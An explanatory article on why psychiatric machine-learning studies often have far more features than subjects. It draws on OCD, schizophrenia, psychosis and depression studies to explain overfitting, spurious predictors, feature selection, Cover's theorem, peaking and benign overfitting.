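# More features than subjects in psychiatric machine learning: overfitting, feature selection and spurious predictors

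## Why psychiatric studies have more features than subjects

Psychiatric machine learning uses algorithms to find patterns in data about people with mental disorders and apply those patterns to new people, usually to predict a diagnosis, the course of an illness or the response to a treatment. One brain scan or blood sample can give thousands of numbers about a person, and a genetic test can give millions. But patients are hard to recruit, and many studies have only a few dozen or a few hundred.

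A table of such data, with a row for each person and a column for each measurement, has far more columns than rows. Iniesta, Stahl and McGuffin (2016), in *Machine learning, statistical learning and the future of biological research in psychiatry*, call this the high-dimensional data problem. With so many columns, a model can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns among the people in the table and then does worse on everyone else. Some columns will also be spurious predictors, which appear to predict the outcome only by luck or because they track something else, such as which hospital a patient attended. Researchers try to reduce these problems with feature selection, which keeps some columns and discards the rest, and with regularisation, which penalises large weights in the model.

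### Predicting who will recover

In *Evaluating clinical and neuroimaging predictors for cognitive-behavioral therapy outcome in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, Tochadse, Klawohn and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) would be in remission after therapy, using measures that a clinic can take before therapy starts. Up to half of OCD patients do not reach remission with this therapy, so a usable forecast would let clinicians add to or change the treatment from the start. The study began with 142 patients at a university outpatient clinic in Berlin. Remission meant a final score below 12 on the Yale-Brown scale, a standard rating of OCD severity. The researchers had outcomes for 119 patients, of whom 60 had remitted and 59 had not.

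A feature, or predictor, is a quantity measured for each person that a model may use. Examples are age, a score for compulsive washing, and the thickness of one patch of cortex. The letter n stands for the number of subjects and p for the number of features. The Berlin study had n = 119 and p = 31 for clinical and demographic measures alone, which is manageable. Its scans of brain activity at rest covered 80 patients and gave more than 30,000 features.

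A forecast is useful only if it holds for people whose data was not used to build the model. Researchers therefore divide their subjects into a training set, which they use to build the model, and a test set, which they use to evaluate it. The model receives the test subjects' features but not their outcomes, and the researchers compare its predictions with the actual outcomes. A sample of 119 patients is hard to divide because each patient placed in the test set leaves one fewer for training.

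Cross-validation is the usual solution. Tochadse and colleagues split their patients into seven parts of about 17, built a model on six parts and tested it on the seventh, then repeated this until every patient had been tested once. Choosing a model's settings by its results on the test patients would overstate its performance, so the team split each training portion of about 102 patients again, into five parts, to choose the settings. Nested cross-validation is cross-validation run inside cross-validation, with all selection and tuning redone in each training portion. The team repeated the whole procedure ten times with different random splits.

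Plain accuracy, the share of patients whom a model classifies correctly, is misleading when one outcome is more common than the other. If 20 out of 100 patients remit, a rule that predicts "no remission" for everybody is 80% accurate but useless. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of remitters classified correctly and the share of non-remitters classified correctly. This rule classifies 0% of remitters and 100% of non-remitters correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as chance.

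Most models produce a graded score rather than a yes or no. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is calculated from these scores, is the probability that a randomly chosen remitter scores higher than a randomly chosen non-remitter. The 60 remitters and 59 non-remitters in Berlin form 3,540 such pairs, and a model with an AUC of 0.7 would rank the remitter higher in 2,478 of them. Assigning scores at random would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

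The Berlin models that used all the clinical features predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 64% to 66%, and models that used only brain measures reached 44% to 56%. None passed a permutation test, in which researchers compare a model's performance with that of models trained on repeatedly shuffled outcomes, where there is nothing to learn.

### What one person's record holds

A clinical scale is a list of items that a clinician or the patient rates. The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, common in schizophrenia trials, has 30 items. A researcher can enter the total score as one feature or each item as a separate feature. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025) used 33 features: the 30 items, age, sex and whether the patient received an antipsychotic or placebo. It had outcomes for 4,634 patients from 18 trials,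 or about 140 patients per feature. Few psychiatric data sets have nearly so many patients per feature. An earlier analysis of trials from the same data provider, by Chekroud and colleagues, used up to 217 predictors with 1,032 to 1,414 training patients.

Even a questionnaire study can have more features than subjects if its model includes interactions. An interaction term is the product of two features and lets the effect of one depend on the other, as when poor sleep matters for older patients but not for younger ones. Thirty-three features form 528 pairs and 5,456 triples. The 31 clinical features in the Berlin study form 465 pairs, so a model with a term for every pair would have had about four times as many features as patients.

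A brain scan is a three-dimensional grid of small cubes called voxels, each with a brightness value. The structural scans in the Berlin study had 192 slices of 256 by 256 voxels, or about 12.6 million voxels per person, though many of these lie outside the brain. The resting scans, which track brain activity while the patient lies still, had a coarser grid of about 780,000 voxels, recorded 350 times over roughly six minutes.

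Few studies need all the data in a scan. Rashid and Calhoun (2020), in *Towards a brain‐based predictome of mental illness*, surveyed about 250 prediction studies and sorted their features into voxel-based, region-based and network-based ones. For region-based features, researchers use an atlas to divide the brain into named areas and keep one or two numbers for each. Tochadse and colleagues reduced each structural scan to 496 volumes and thicknesses in this way.

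Studies of brain activity commonly use functional connectivity, the correlation between the activity of two brain regions during a scan. *Transdiagnostic similarities and distinctions in brain networks associated with autistic social impairments* is typical. It uses an atlas of 268 regions, which gives a 268 × 268 table of correlations for each person. The table is symmetrical and its diagonal only holds each region's correlation with itself, so the number of distinct connections is 268 × 267 / 2 = 35,778. This number grows with the square of the number of regions. The 248 regions in the Berlin study give 30,628 connections. Pope, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Coupling and Longitudinal Outcome Prediction in First-Episode Psychosis*, used a finer atlas of 419 regions, which gives 87,571 connections, and had at most 49 patients in any one model.

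So the number of features (p) is partly the researchers' choice. Tochadse and colleagues also reduced the same resting scans to nine summary measures of the whole network. Researchers determine p when they choose an atlas and a type of feature, often before anyone has looked at the number of subjects (n).

In genetic studies, each common variant gives one feature, the number of copies of a given version that a person carries (zero, one or two). Iniesta and colleagues note that genome-wide studies routinely produce millions of data points. The largest recruit tens of thousands of people, but they mostly compare patients with healthy controls. Studies of drug response are much smaller. *Decoding psychotropic-induced metabolic disturbances* cites a genome-wide study of the response to risperidone, an antipsychotic, with 189 patients. Researchers often compress the variants into a polygenic score,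 a weighted sum that counts as a single feature. The depression score in *Plasma Proteomic Landscape of Multidimensional Sleep Health and Its Association With Depression* sums 21,510 variants.

Gene expression, the amount of RNA that cells make from each gene, gives one feature per gene. *Multiancestry and Multitrait GWAS Meta‐Analysis on Schizophrenia* had 10,498 genes after merging five data sets.

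DNA methylation provides even more features. It is a chemical tag on DNA that affects how active a gene is, and the usual laboratory array measures it at about 850,000 sites. Carvalho Silva, Zareifi and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Review of Longitudinal DNA Methylomic Changes Associated with Treatment Response*, found seven studies that tracked methylation across the whole genome while people received treatment for depression. The smallest had 12 patients. The largest, by Fiori and colleagues, had 133 patients and 816,087 usable sites, or more than 6,000 features for each patient. Studies that relate methylation before treatment to the later outcome are a little bigger, with 230 patients in *Epigenome-Wide DNA Methylation in Unipolar Depression* and up to 336 in *Epigenetic markers of disease risk and psychotherapy response in anxiety disorders*, but they still have far fewer patients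 than features.

Studies of immune markers can have anywhere from four to several thousand features. The smallest sets contain a few proteins that signal inflammation, such as interleukin-6 and C-reactive protein, which recur in the 30 studies reviewed in *Prognostic Biomarkers and Precision Psychiatry* (Béjar-Botello, Jiménez-Fernández and colleagues, 2026). *Towards causal inference-based antidepressant selection with brain and blood biomarkers* (Barac, Grant and colleagues, 2025) had 50 immune and metabolic markers for 212 people with depression. Commercial panels measure far more. *A stratified treatment algorithm in psychiatry*, the plan for the Psych-STRATA project, is to measure more than 5,400 proteins in about 900 blood samples, then check up to 380 of those proteins in about 6,000 samples.

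Laboratory preparation also affects the number of features. *Blood-based proteomics for schizophrenia* compares two research groups that used the same type of instrument. One first removed the 14 most abundant proteins from the plasma and identified 907 proteins, while the other left the plasma as it was and identified 248 in 77 patients and 61 controls.

| Measure | Study | Subjects (n) | Features (p) | Features per subject |
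|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom items, age, sex, treatment | Hieronymus and colleagues | 4,634 | 33 | 0.007 |
| Clinical and demographic measures | Tochadse and colleagues | 119 | 31 | 0.3 |
| Brain volumes and thicknesses | Tochadse and colleagues | 90 | 496 | 5.5 |
| Functional connectivity, 248 regions | Tochadse and colleagues | 80 | 30,628 | 383 |
| Functional connectivity, 419 regions | Pope and colleagues | 49 | 87,571 | 1,787 |
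| DNA methylation | Fiori and colleagues, in the review by Carvalho Silva and colleagues | 133 | 816,087 | 6,136 |
| Immune and metabolic markers | Barac and colleagues | 212 | 50 | 0.2 |

Thousands of features are a problem only when there are too few subjects. The sleep and depression study with the polygenic score also measured 2,923 blood proteins, but it did so in about 50,000 participants of UK Biobank, a very large British health cohort, which gives about 17 people per protein. However, a general cohort like this cannot replace a group of patients who all started the same treatment and whose response researchers followed, and those groups are small.

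### Why n stays small

Every extra subject requires scanner time, laboratory work and hours of skilled interviewing, and researchers then have to wait for the outcome. The OCD patients in Berlin attended an average of 47 therapy sessions before researchers could tell whether they had remitted. Studies also tend to collect expensive measures from fewer people than cheap ones. *Predicting incident cardio-metabolic disease* uses a cohort in which a panel of 243 blood markers was available for only some of the depressed participants and some of the healthy ones.

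Finding suitable patients is slow. Pope and colleagues used data from a trial that recruited 90 young people with a first episode of psychosis at a Melbourne service between 2008 and 2016, about ten a year. Some patients would receive placebo, so the trial accepted only people with almost no previous antipsychotic medication, less than six months of untreated psychosis, a low risk of suicide or violence, and stable housing. Only 58 of the 90 had a brain scan at the start, and 39 had a second one three months later.

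Dropout reduces the number of subjects further. The 18 trials that Hieronymus and colleagues pooled had randomised 6,689 patients, but about 2,000 of them had no symptom rating at four weeks. At that point, 72% of patients on an antipsychotic still had data, compared with 61% on placebo. The patients who remain are therefore not a random sample of those who entered, and a model built on them may not apply to those who left.

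Some outcomes are also rare, so the number of subjects overstates how much information a study has about them. People at ultra-high risk of psychosis, for example, have mild or brief psychotic symptoms, or a family risk together with declining functioning. *Structural and Functional Neuroimaging Biomarkers as Predictors of Psychosis Conversion* (Martinotti, Piro and colleagues, 2026) covers 25 imaging studies with 2,436 such people, of whom 627 developed psychosis. The average study had 97 participants and 25 conversions, so a model would have only 25 examples from which to learn what distinguishes people who convert. The conversion rate has also been falling, from about 35% in studies from the 1990s to 15–20% in recent cohorts.

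Larger studies help, but recruiting more widely to fill them brings in fewer cases per hundred subjects. The Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia programme needed 43 sites on five continents to enrol 2,040 people at high risk, or about 47 per site. At a conversion rate of 15–20%, that would yield about 300 to 400 cases. *Sample Ascertainment and Recruitment Sources in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia Program* (Addington, Shalev and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-referral was the most common route into the study, at 36.5%, and that self-referred participants tended to have milder symptoms and function better than the rest. It also cites earlier research that found lower conversion rates when researchers recruit from the general population rather than from clinics.

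*Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* (Khalsa, Barch and colleagues, 2026), a position paper of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, concludes that no single laboratory or company can do work on this scale. Researchers disagree about how many subjects would be enough, but few individual clinics could recruit more than a few hundred.

### Combining measures raises p and lowers n

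Symptoms, scans and blood tests capture different things about a patient, so researchers combine them in the hope of predicting better than they could with any one alone. The number of features, p, is then the sum of the separate counts. Each added measure can reduce the number of subjects, n, but never increase it, because n includes only people who have all the measures.

The study by Barac and colleagues shows both effects. It used data from EMBARC, a multi-site trial that randomised 296 people with depression to the antidepressant sertraline or to placebo. Functional brain scans were available for 278 people (7,260 features), brain-wave recordings by electroencephalography (EEG) for 275 (29,700 features) and the blood markers for 212 (50 features), for a total of 37,010 features. Remission status at week 16 was recorded for only 197 people, and 118 of these had every kind of measure.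 The researchers trained their models on patients who were taking sertraline in the second half of the trial, which left 70. They cut the 37,010 features to 18 before fitting any model.

Dropping patients with incomplete data also makes it harder to tell whether extra features improve prediction. Among patients on sertraline, a model with just age, sex and race had an AUC of 0.59, and the model with all the features, including scans and blood tests, had 0.74. The first figure comes from 119 patients and the second from the 70 with complete data, so part of the gain may come from the difference in patients. The confidence intervals, 0.44 to 0.78 and 0.64 to 0.92, also overlap considerably.

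A Canadian project got a smaller improvement from combining different kinds of data. *Prediction of depression treatment outcome from multimodal data* reports on 192 adults taking the antidepressant escitalopram. The researchers arranged their variables in two tiers, with 134 in the first and 1,152 in the second, to keep the number of variables in some proportion to the number of subjects. Combining clinical, imaging and molecular measures from the first tier gave a mean balanced accuracy of 57%, compared with 54% for one kind of measure at a time, and using the second tier brought no further improvement.

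How fast n falls is easy to underestimate. Suppose a team recruits 300 patients and ends up with usable scans from 80% of them, genotypes from 85%, blood results from 75% and outcomes from 70%. None of those figures would alarm anyone. If the gaps are independent of one another, the number of people with complete data is

300 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.70 ≈ 107.

Just over a third of the sample remains. In five-fold cross-validation, each model would train on about 86 of these people, and if a third of them remit, fewer than 30 would be remitters.

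This estimate assumes that gaps in the different types of data are independent. If the same people account for all the gaps, everyone with an outcome also has everything else, and 210 people remain. If the gaps fall on different people as far as possible, 90% of the sample lacks something and 30 people remain. EMBARC gives a rough check on the independence assumption. Multiplying its four proportions by 296 predicts about 123 people with complete data, and the actual number was 118.

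Requiring the same measure at two time points also reduces the number of subjects. In *Effects of 6-months of SSRI use on DNA-methylation and gene expression*, only 18 of the people who started an antidepressant gave methylation samples both before and after.

Researchers can keep people with missing data by imputing, which means estimating each missing value from the rest of the data. Iniesta and colleagues recommend this over dropping people, since those with gaps may differ systematically from those without. They also warn that careless handling of missing data can make a model look more accurate than it is. Imputation works best for scattered gaps. Someone who never had a scan is missing 35,778 connections, and there is little data to estimate them from. Another option is to include in the model's input which kinds of measure each person has. *Multimodal behavioral phenotyping for depressive-spectrum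 classification and severity estimation* did this with 3,773 features from eye tracking, facial behaviour and speech, and so kept all 186 participants when only 168 had complete data.

### Unlike measures and unlike patients

The blocks of features in the combined table can also differ enormously in size. In EMBARC, four out of five features came from the EEG and about one in 700 from the blood. If no feature had any relation to remission, and a researcher kept every feature that passed a test which one in 20 unrelated features passes by chance, the list would contain two or three blood markers and almost 1,500 EEG features. Barac and colleagues avoided this imbalance by taking the top five features from each kind of measure. Representing each kind equally was their own judgement, since the data did not determine how many features each should contribute.

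Features also come in different units. Age may be tens of years, a correlation lies between −1 and 1, and the volume of a brain region may be thousands of cubic millimetres. Many algorithms are sensitive to the size of the numbers, so researchers usually rescale every feature to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Tochadse and colleagues did this with averages from the training patients only. Rescaling does not remove noise, however, and some features are much noisier than others. On the 92-protein panel in *Cardiovascular protein profiling in patients with first-episode psychosis*, 80 proteins were detectable in more than 90% of blood samples, seven in 70–89%, and the other five in fewer. After rescaling, a protein that the instrument barely detects has the same average and standard deviation as one that it measures well.

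Many features also overlap in what they measure. People inherit DNA in blocks, so neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. The 35,778 connections in a 268-region atlas all come from the same 268 activity traces, and each region contributes to 267 of them. This overlap helps in one respect, because the data contain fewer independent quantities than features, but it also makes it harder to tell which features matter. Iniesta and colleagues point out that correlation between features makes the weights in a conventional regression model uncertain and hard to interpret.

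Pooling data from several sites increases the number of subjects, but it also introduces differences unrelated to illness. If one site happens to treat sicker patients, its equipment can become a false predictor of outcome. The EMBARC sites recorded EEG on different systems, with 60 to 128 electrodes, and the researchers had to harmonise the recordings afterwards. Laboratories have a similar problem, the batch effect, in which samples processed together resemble one another. For this reason, two of the methylation studies in the review by Carvalho Silva and colleagues put each patient's before and after samples on the same plate. Results can also depend on which blood fraction is used. *Blood-based proteomics for schizophrenia* cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies that found 197 candidate proteins, only 20 of which appeared in both plasma and serum, the fluid left after blood clots.

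Patients also differ, even when they share a diagnosis. Psychiatric diagnoses rest on symptoms, and the same symptom can occur in several disorders. Khalsa and colleagues give the examples of anhedonia (the loss of pleasure) and slowed movement, which also occur in Parkinson's disease and after stroke. Tochadse and colleagues note that two people with the same total on the Yale-Brown scale may have quite different obsessions, causes and cognitive profiles. Across the schizophrenia and schizoaffective disorder trials that Hieronymus and colleagues pooled, the remission rate at about four weeks among patients still in the trial ranged from 19% to 70%, using the same definition of remission.

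This mixing makes the shortage of subjects worse, because a model must learn each pattern from only part of the sample. If the 119 OCD patients in Berlin were really two equal groups, with different features predicting recovery in each, a model would have about 60 people from whom to learn each pattern. It would still have the same number of features, and no labels showing who belonged to which group.

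## How a model with too many features fits noise

A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. A perfect fit to the training subjects means finding weights w that satisfy

Xw = y

where X is the table of features, with one row per subject, and y is the list of their outcomes. This is a system of n equations with p unknown weights. If p is smaller than n, there is usually no exact solution and the model can only come close. If p equals n there is normally one exact solution, and if p is larger than n there are infinitely many. The exceptions are tables in which one subject's row is a weighted sum of other subjects' rows, which is rare with finely graded measurements.

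Suppose two patients have three features each. Patient A has the values 1, 0, 1 and improves by 3 points. Patient B has the values 0, 1, 1 and improves by 5. The weights (3, 5, 0) fit both patients exactly, but so do (0, 2, 3) and any other set of the form (3 − t, 5 − t, t). For a new patient with the values 1, 1, 0, the first set predicts an improvement of 8 points and the second predicts 2, and the training data can't show which set is better.

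Exact weights would also exist if the two improvements had been any other numbers, even dice rolls. A researcher with at least as many features as subjects can therefore be sure of a perfect fit before seeing any outcomes, so the fit is no evidence that the features are related to the outcome. The largest model in the study by Pope and colleagues used 87,571 connections from 49 patients, so one could choose 87,522 of the weights freely and still fit every patient.

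### Boundaries that separate any two groups

The same thing happens with yes-or-no outcomes. A linear classifier draws a flat boundary through the space of features (a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three) and predicts remission for everyone on one side of it. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n subjects as remitters and non-remitters. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many of these labellings a flat boundary through the origin can separate without a single mistake:

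2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, p − 1)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula requires the subjects to be in general position, which means that every set of p or fewer of their rows is linearly independent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the number of separable labellings by adding subjects one at a time. Any labelling that a boundary could separate before a new subject was added is still separable with at least one label for that subject. Both labels work if the boundary can pass exactly through the new subject's point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through that point removes one dimension, so the count for n + 1 subjects and p features is the count for n subjects and p features plus the count for n subjects and p − 1 features. Repeating this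 step from a single subject upwards gives the formula.

Four subjects have 16 possible labellings. A boundary can separate 8 of them with two features, 14 with three and all 16 with four. Once p reaches n, the terms in the bracket add up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the total is 2ⁿ and every labelling is separable. The change is quite sudden in larger samples. For 100 subjects, a boundary can separate about 2% of labellings with 40 features, half with 50 and about 98% with 60. According to 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, an article on a pattern-recognition website, this is the source of an old rule of thumb that there should be at most half as many features as subjects.

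Perfect separation takes fewer features when one group is much larger than the other, as with many psychiatric outcomes. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, studied logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with normally distributed features. With random labels and equal groups, perfect separation becomes possible when the ratio of features to subjects (p/n) reaches 0.5, as Cover found. If 90% of people are in one group, the threshold falls to about 0.255. In a sample of 100 people at risk of psychosis, 10 of whom develop it, about 26 features unrelated to the outcome would be enough. This theory is for very large samples. Even in simulations with 4,000 subjects, the transition was spread over ratios from 0.24 to 0.28, and with 100 subjects the range would be wider. Once separation is possible, standard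 logistic regression has no best set of weights, because scaling up weights that separate the groups always improves the fit.

A real relationship between features and outcome also lowers the threshold, so perfect training accuracy doesn't show whether a model has found a strong signal or simply has plenty of features. The Berlin OCD study had 31 clinical features and about 102 patients in each training set. That ratio, 0.30, is below the threshold for random labels in equal groups. Adding a term for every pair of features would have made it possible to classify every training patient correctly, whatever the labels.

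### The best of 10,000 useless features

Even before fitting a model, a researcher who looks through enough features will find some that appear to predict the outcome. The correlation between two unrelated quantities is zero on average, but in a sample of n people it typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. For 50 people that is 0.14, and most chance correlations are no more than twice that size. But among 10,000 unrelated features measured in 50 people, about one should have a correlation of roughly 0.52 or larger, positive or negative. A feature with a correlation of 0.52 would account for 27% of the variation in outcome in that sample, but it would not help predict the outcome in other people.

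The table gives the size of correlation that one useless feature should reach, on average, if the outcome is normally distributed.

| Useless features | 50 subjects | 200 subjects | 1,000 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

The largest chance correlation depends much more on the number of subjects than on the number of features. Going from 10,000 features to a million raises it by 0.11 at n = 50, while going from 50 subjects to 1,000 lowers it by 0.40. But with samples as small as those in psychiatry, a million features can still produce large chance correlations. In the methylation study by Fiori and colleagues, with 816,087 sites and 133 patients, one site should reach a correlation of about 0.41 even if none were related to treatment response. Iniesta and colleagues point out that strict corrections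 for multiple testing guard against chance correlations but also discard real features with small effects, which are probably common in psychiatric disorders.

Combining several features produces even closer chance fits. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) define the maximum spurious correlation as the highest correlation between an outcome and any weighted combination of s out of p features, when the outcome is unrelated to all p. This maximum rises quickly as s increases. In simulations with 1,000 features, it changed only a little when half of them were strongly correlated with one another (r = 0.8), so correlations among psychiatric features probably offer little protection against chance fits.

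Fan and colleagues' real example used gene expression in 90 people. They tried to predict the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements, and an automatic method kept 25 of these. The fitted values correlated at 0.92 with the real ones. Fan and colleagues argue that this correlation should be compared with the highest one that any 25 of 47,292 useless features could reach in 90 people. That highest correlation varies by chance, and they call a result spurious if it does not exceed the 90th or 95th percentile of its distribution.

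### How useless features dilute a useful one

Suppose that one feature really differs between patients who will remit and those who will not, and that the other p − 1 features are noise. A simple classifier estimates the average of every feature in each group and weights each feature by the difference between its two estimated averages. It then assigns a new patient to the group with the closer averages.

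Let the true difference on the useful feature be δ, in standard deviations. Assume that the features are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1 within each group, and that each group has n/2 training patients. The useful feature then gets a weight of about δ. The useless features should get weights of zero, but their estimated differences vary by chance with a variance of 4/n, so each adds about 4/n to the sum of the squared weights. A new patient's score lies on average δ²/2 to the correct side of the boundary, and has a standard deviation equal to the square root of that sum. The share of new patients whom the classifier gets right is therefore about

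Φ(δ² / (2√(δ² + 4p/n)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. This is a special case of a theorem by Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*.

| Features (p) | δ = 1, n = 100 | δ = 1, n = 1,000 | δ = 0.5, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 59% |
| 10 | 66% | 69% | 56% |
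| 100 | 59% | 66% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 59% | 51% |

The useful feature is the same in every row, and the classifier still gives it about the right weight. But each useless feature also shifts a new patient's score slightly in a random direction, and these shifts add up. Only the ratio p/n matters for a given δ, so ten times as many features need ten times as many subjects. To get back to 66% with 1,000 features, a study would need 10,000 people.

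These percentages illustrate the mechanism but are not forecasts for a particular data set, because real features overlap and so are not independent. The same mechanism affects other classifiers. In *A new method for identifying bivariate differential expression*, researchers added up to 100 noise features to simulated data on 80 subjects, and performance worsened for four very different classifiers: a support vector machine, random forests, AdaBoost and quadratic discriminant analysis.

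### Why accuracy can peak at an intermediate number of features

Most added features are partly informative. When several features carry signal, the sum of their squared differences replaces δ² in the formula. A new feature adds its squared difference to this sum but also adds 4/n of noise, so accuracy rises only if the added signal outweighs the added noise. If the first feature has δ = 1 and there are 100 subjects, a second feature improves the classifier only if the groups differ on it by more than about 0.19 standard deviations. With 1,000 subjects, the threshold is about 0.06. A feature that is truly related to the outcome can therefore still make predictions worse in a small study.

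If researchers add features in order of usefulness, accuracy tends to rise at first and later fall. This is the peaking phenomenon. G. F. Hughes derived a version of it in 1968 by averaging over all possible problems of a certain kind, as *Classification and Error Estimation for Discrete Data* recounts, and found that the best number of features goes up with the number of subjects. Dougherty, Hua and Sima (2009), in *Performance of Feature Selection Methods*, explain the peak by splitting a classifier's expected error into three parts:

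expected error = lowest possible error + cost of restricting the model + cost of estimating it

Leaving features out raises the second part of the error, because the model can't use any signal they carry, while adding features raises the third, because the model has to estimate more weights from the same subjects. With few subjects, this estimation error rises steeply as features are added, so accuracy peaks at a smaller number of features.

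Fan and Fan simulated data with 4,500 features, of which about 90 carried signal, most of it weak. They trained a classifier on 30 subjects per group, tested it on 200 per group, and repeated this 100 times. With all 4,500 features, the classifier was wrong about 25% of the time. When they ranked the features using only the training subjects and kept the best number of them, it was wrong 1.3% of the time. Their automatic rule for choosing the number of features selected about 30 on average, far fewer than the 90 with signal. The error rates were this low because a few features differed greatly between the groups. When Fan and Fan weakened the signals, the error with all features rose towards 50%.

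The number of features at which accuracy peaks depends heavily on the classifier and on how correlated the features are. Hua, Xiong and colleagues (2005) simulated up to 30 equally informative features in *Optimal number of features as a function of sample size*. For linear discriminant analysis, which has to estimate the correlations between features as well as their averages, the best number with 50 subjects was 19 if the features were slightly correlated and 4 if they were highly correlated. With 30 subjects, the best numbers were 12 and 3. A linear support vector machine showed no peak up to 30 features.

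The best-known illustration of peaking may exaggerate it. In 1979 G. V. Trunk constructed a problem in which each feature is slightly less useful than the one before but never useless, yet accuracy eventually falls as features are added. 37steps' *trunks example* reruns it with the features in random order, and the peak disappears. It also disappears when a researcher ranks the features by how well they perform on the data at hand. Without the true ranking, good and bad features are mixed together, so accuracy lacks the early rise that makes the peak visible. The noise features still reduce the final accuracy by the same amount, because the order of the features doesn't affect a classifier that uses all of them.

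Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues (2016), in *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, analyzed brain scans from 77 people with autism and 77 without, with 19,900 functional connections per person. They used nested cross-validation to choose how many connections to keep, from about 7 to all 19,900, and the number was usually around 40. The resulting classifiers were 57% to 63% accurate.

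### Models that fit perfectly and still predict well

A model with more features than subjects can generalise, though for a long time the standard lesson was that it cannot. Neural networks and support vector machines kept giving good results in cases that broke this rule. One lecturer, writing on 37steps, taught the rule for 25 years, using Cover's formula as the argument, and then stopped. The formula is correct, but it treats every labelling as equally likely. In real problems, similar people tend to have similar outcomes, so most of the labellings it counts would hardly ever occur.

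*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who showed that modern neural networks can fit their training data perfectly even when the labels are replaced with random ones. Similar networks often predict new cases well when the labels are real. A model with a perfect training score may therefore make good predictions or worthless ones.

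In 2018 Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as in ordinary overfitting. The error is highest around the point where the model can only just fit the training data, which in linear regression is p ≈ n, and then falls again. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) distinguishes this spike from the peaking phenomenon, which comes from adding weak features and is not specifically tied to p = n. Both can appear in one data set. When 37steps ran Trunk's example with 50 training subjects, the error of Fisher's linear discriminant spiked at exactly 50 features.

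The second descent depends on which of the infinitely many exact solutions the model uses. Usually this is the minimum-norm solution, whose squared weights have the smallest sum. For the two patients at the start of this section it is (1/3, 7/3, 8/3), whose squares sum to 12.7, compared with 34 for (3, 5, 0). Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, also reaches this solution in linear regression if all the weights start at zero. When p is only just above n, fitting the noise in the outcomes takes large weights. With many more features, the model can spread the same fit over many small weights, and its predictions become steadier.

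Steadier predictions can still be useless. Hastie and colleagues worked out the error for independent features of equal variance in very large samples. Call the variance in outcome that perfect weights would explain r², the remaining variance σ², and the ratio p/n γ. The error on new subjects, over and above what no model could avoid, is

σ²γ / (1 − γ) if γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ² / (γ − 1) if γ > 1

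If r² and σ² are both 1, so that perfect weights would explain half the variance, the error is 0.11 with one feature for every ten subjects and 9 with nine for every ten. It is about 10 at γ = 1.1, 1.5 at γ = 2 and 1.01 at γ = 10. Predicting the average outcome for everybody would give an error of 1, so in this case the second descent only brings the error back to about what it would be without the features. Hastie and colleagues show that, in this setting, exact fitting always gives a larger error than predicting the average if r² is no larger than σ².

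More features help if a few hidden factors drive both the features and the outcome. Each feature is another noisy reading of the same factors, and averaging over thousands of readings cancels the noise. Hastie and colleagues analysed a version of this case and found that the error kept falling as the number of features rose beyond the number of subjects, and was lowest when features far outnumbered subjects.

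Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when an exact fit to noisy outcomes does almost no harm, which they call benign overfitting. They describe the features by their directions, meaning weighted combinations that are uncorrelated with one another, ordered from the largest variance λ₁ downwards. Beyond the first k directions, the effective number of remaining ones is

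R = (sum of the remaining λ)² / (sum of the remaining λ²)

which equals the actual number if they all have the same variance. The noise in the outcomes then adds an error proportional to k/n + n/R. For this to be small, there must be few important directions compared with n and very many unimportant ones. The model still absorbs all the noise in the training outcomes, but it spreads it over directions in which new patients barely vary, so the predictions hardly change. A further condition is that the total variance, divided by λ₁, must be small compared with n. Otherwise the model cannot recover the signal itself.

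With 100 subjects, five strong directions of variance 1 and 30,000 weak ones of variance 0.0005 each, the noise term is 5/100 + 100/30,000, or about 0.05, and the total variance divided by λ₁ is 20, so overfitting is close to benign. With 30,000 independent features of equal variance, the total variance divided by λ₁ is 30,000, and exact fitting fails.

### Whether psychiatric data meet the conditions

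Brain connectivity data looks promising in one respect, because the connections are so correlated that the data plausibly varies strongly in a limited number of directions and weakly in many others. Rescaling every feature to the same variance does not remove this structure, since it comes from the correlations between features.

The strong directions also have to carry the signal, and they may not, because large differences between scans can come from the scanner, head movement or age. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues cite earlier work in which the accuracy of autism classifiers dropped from about 80% to 60% when researchers moved from one site to several. In their own data, standardising each feature within each site raised the accuracy of the support vector machine from 63% to 68%. Some of the variation between scans evidently came from differences between sites and made classification harder.

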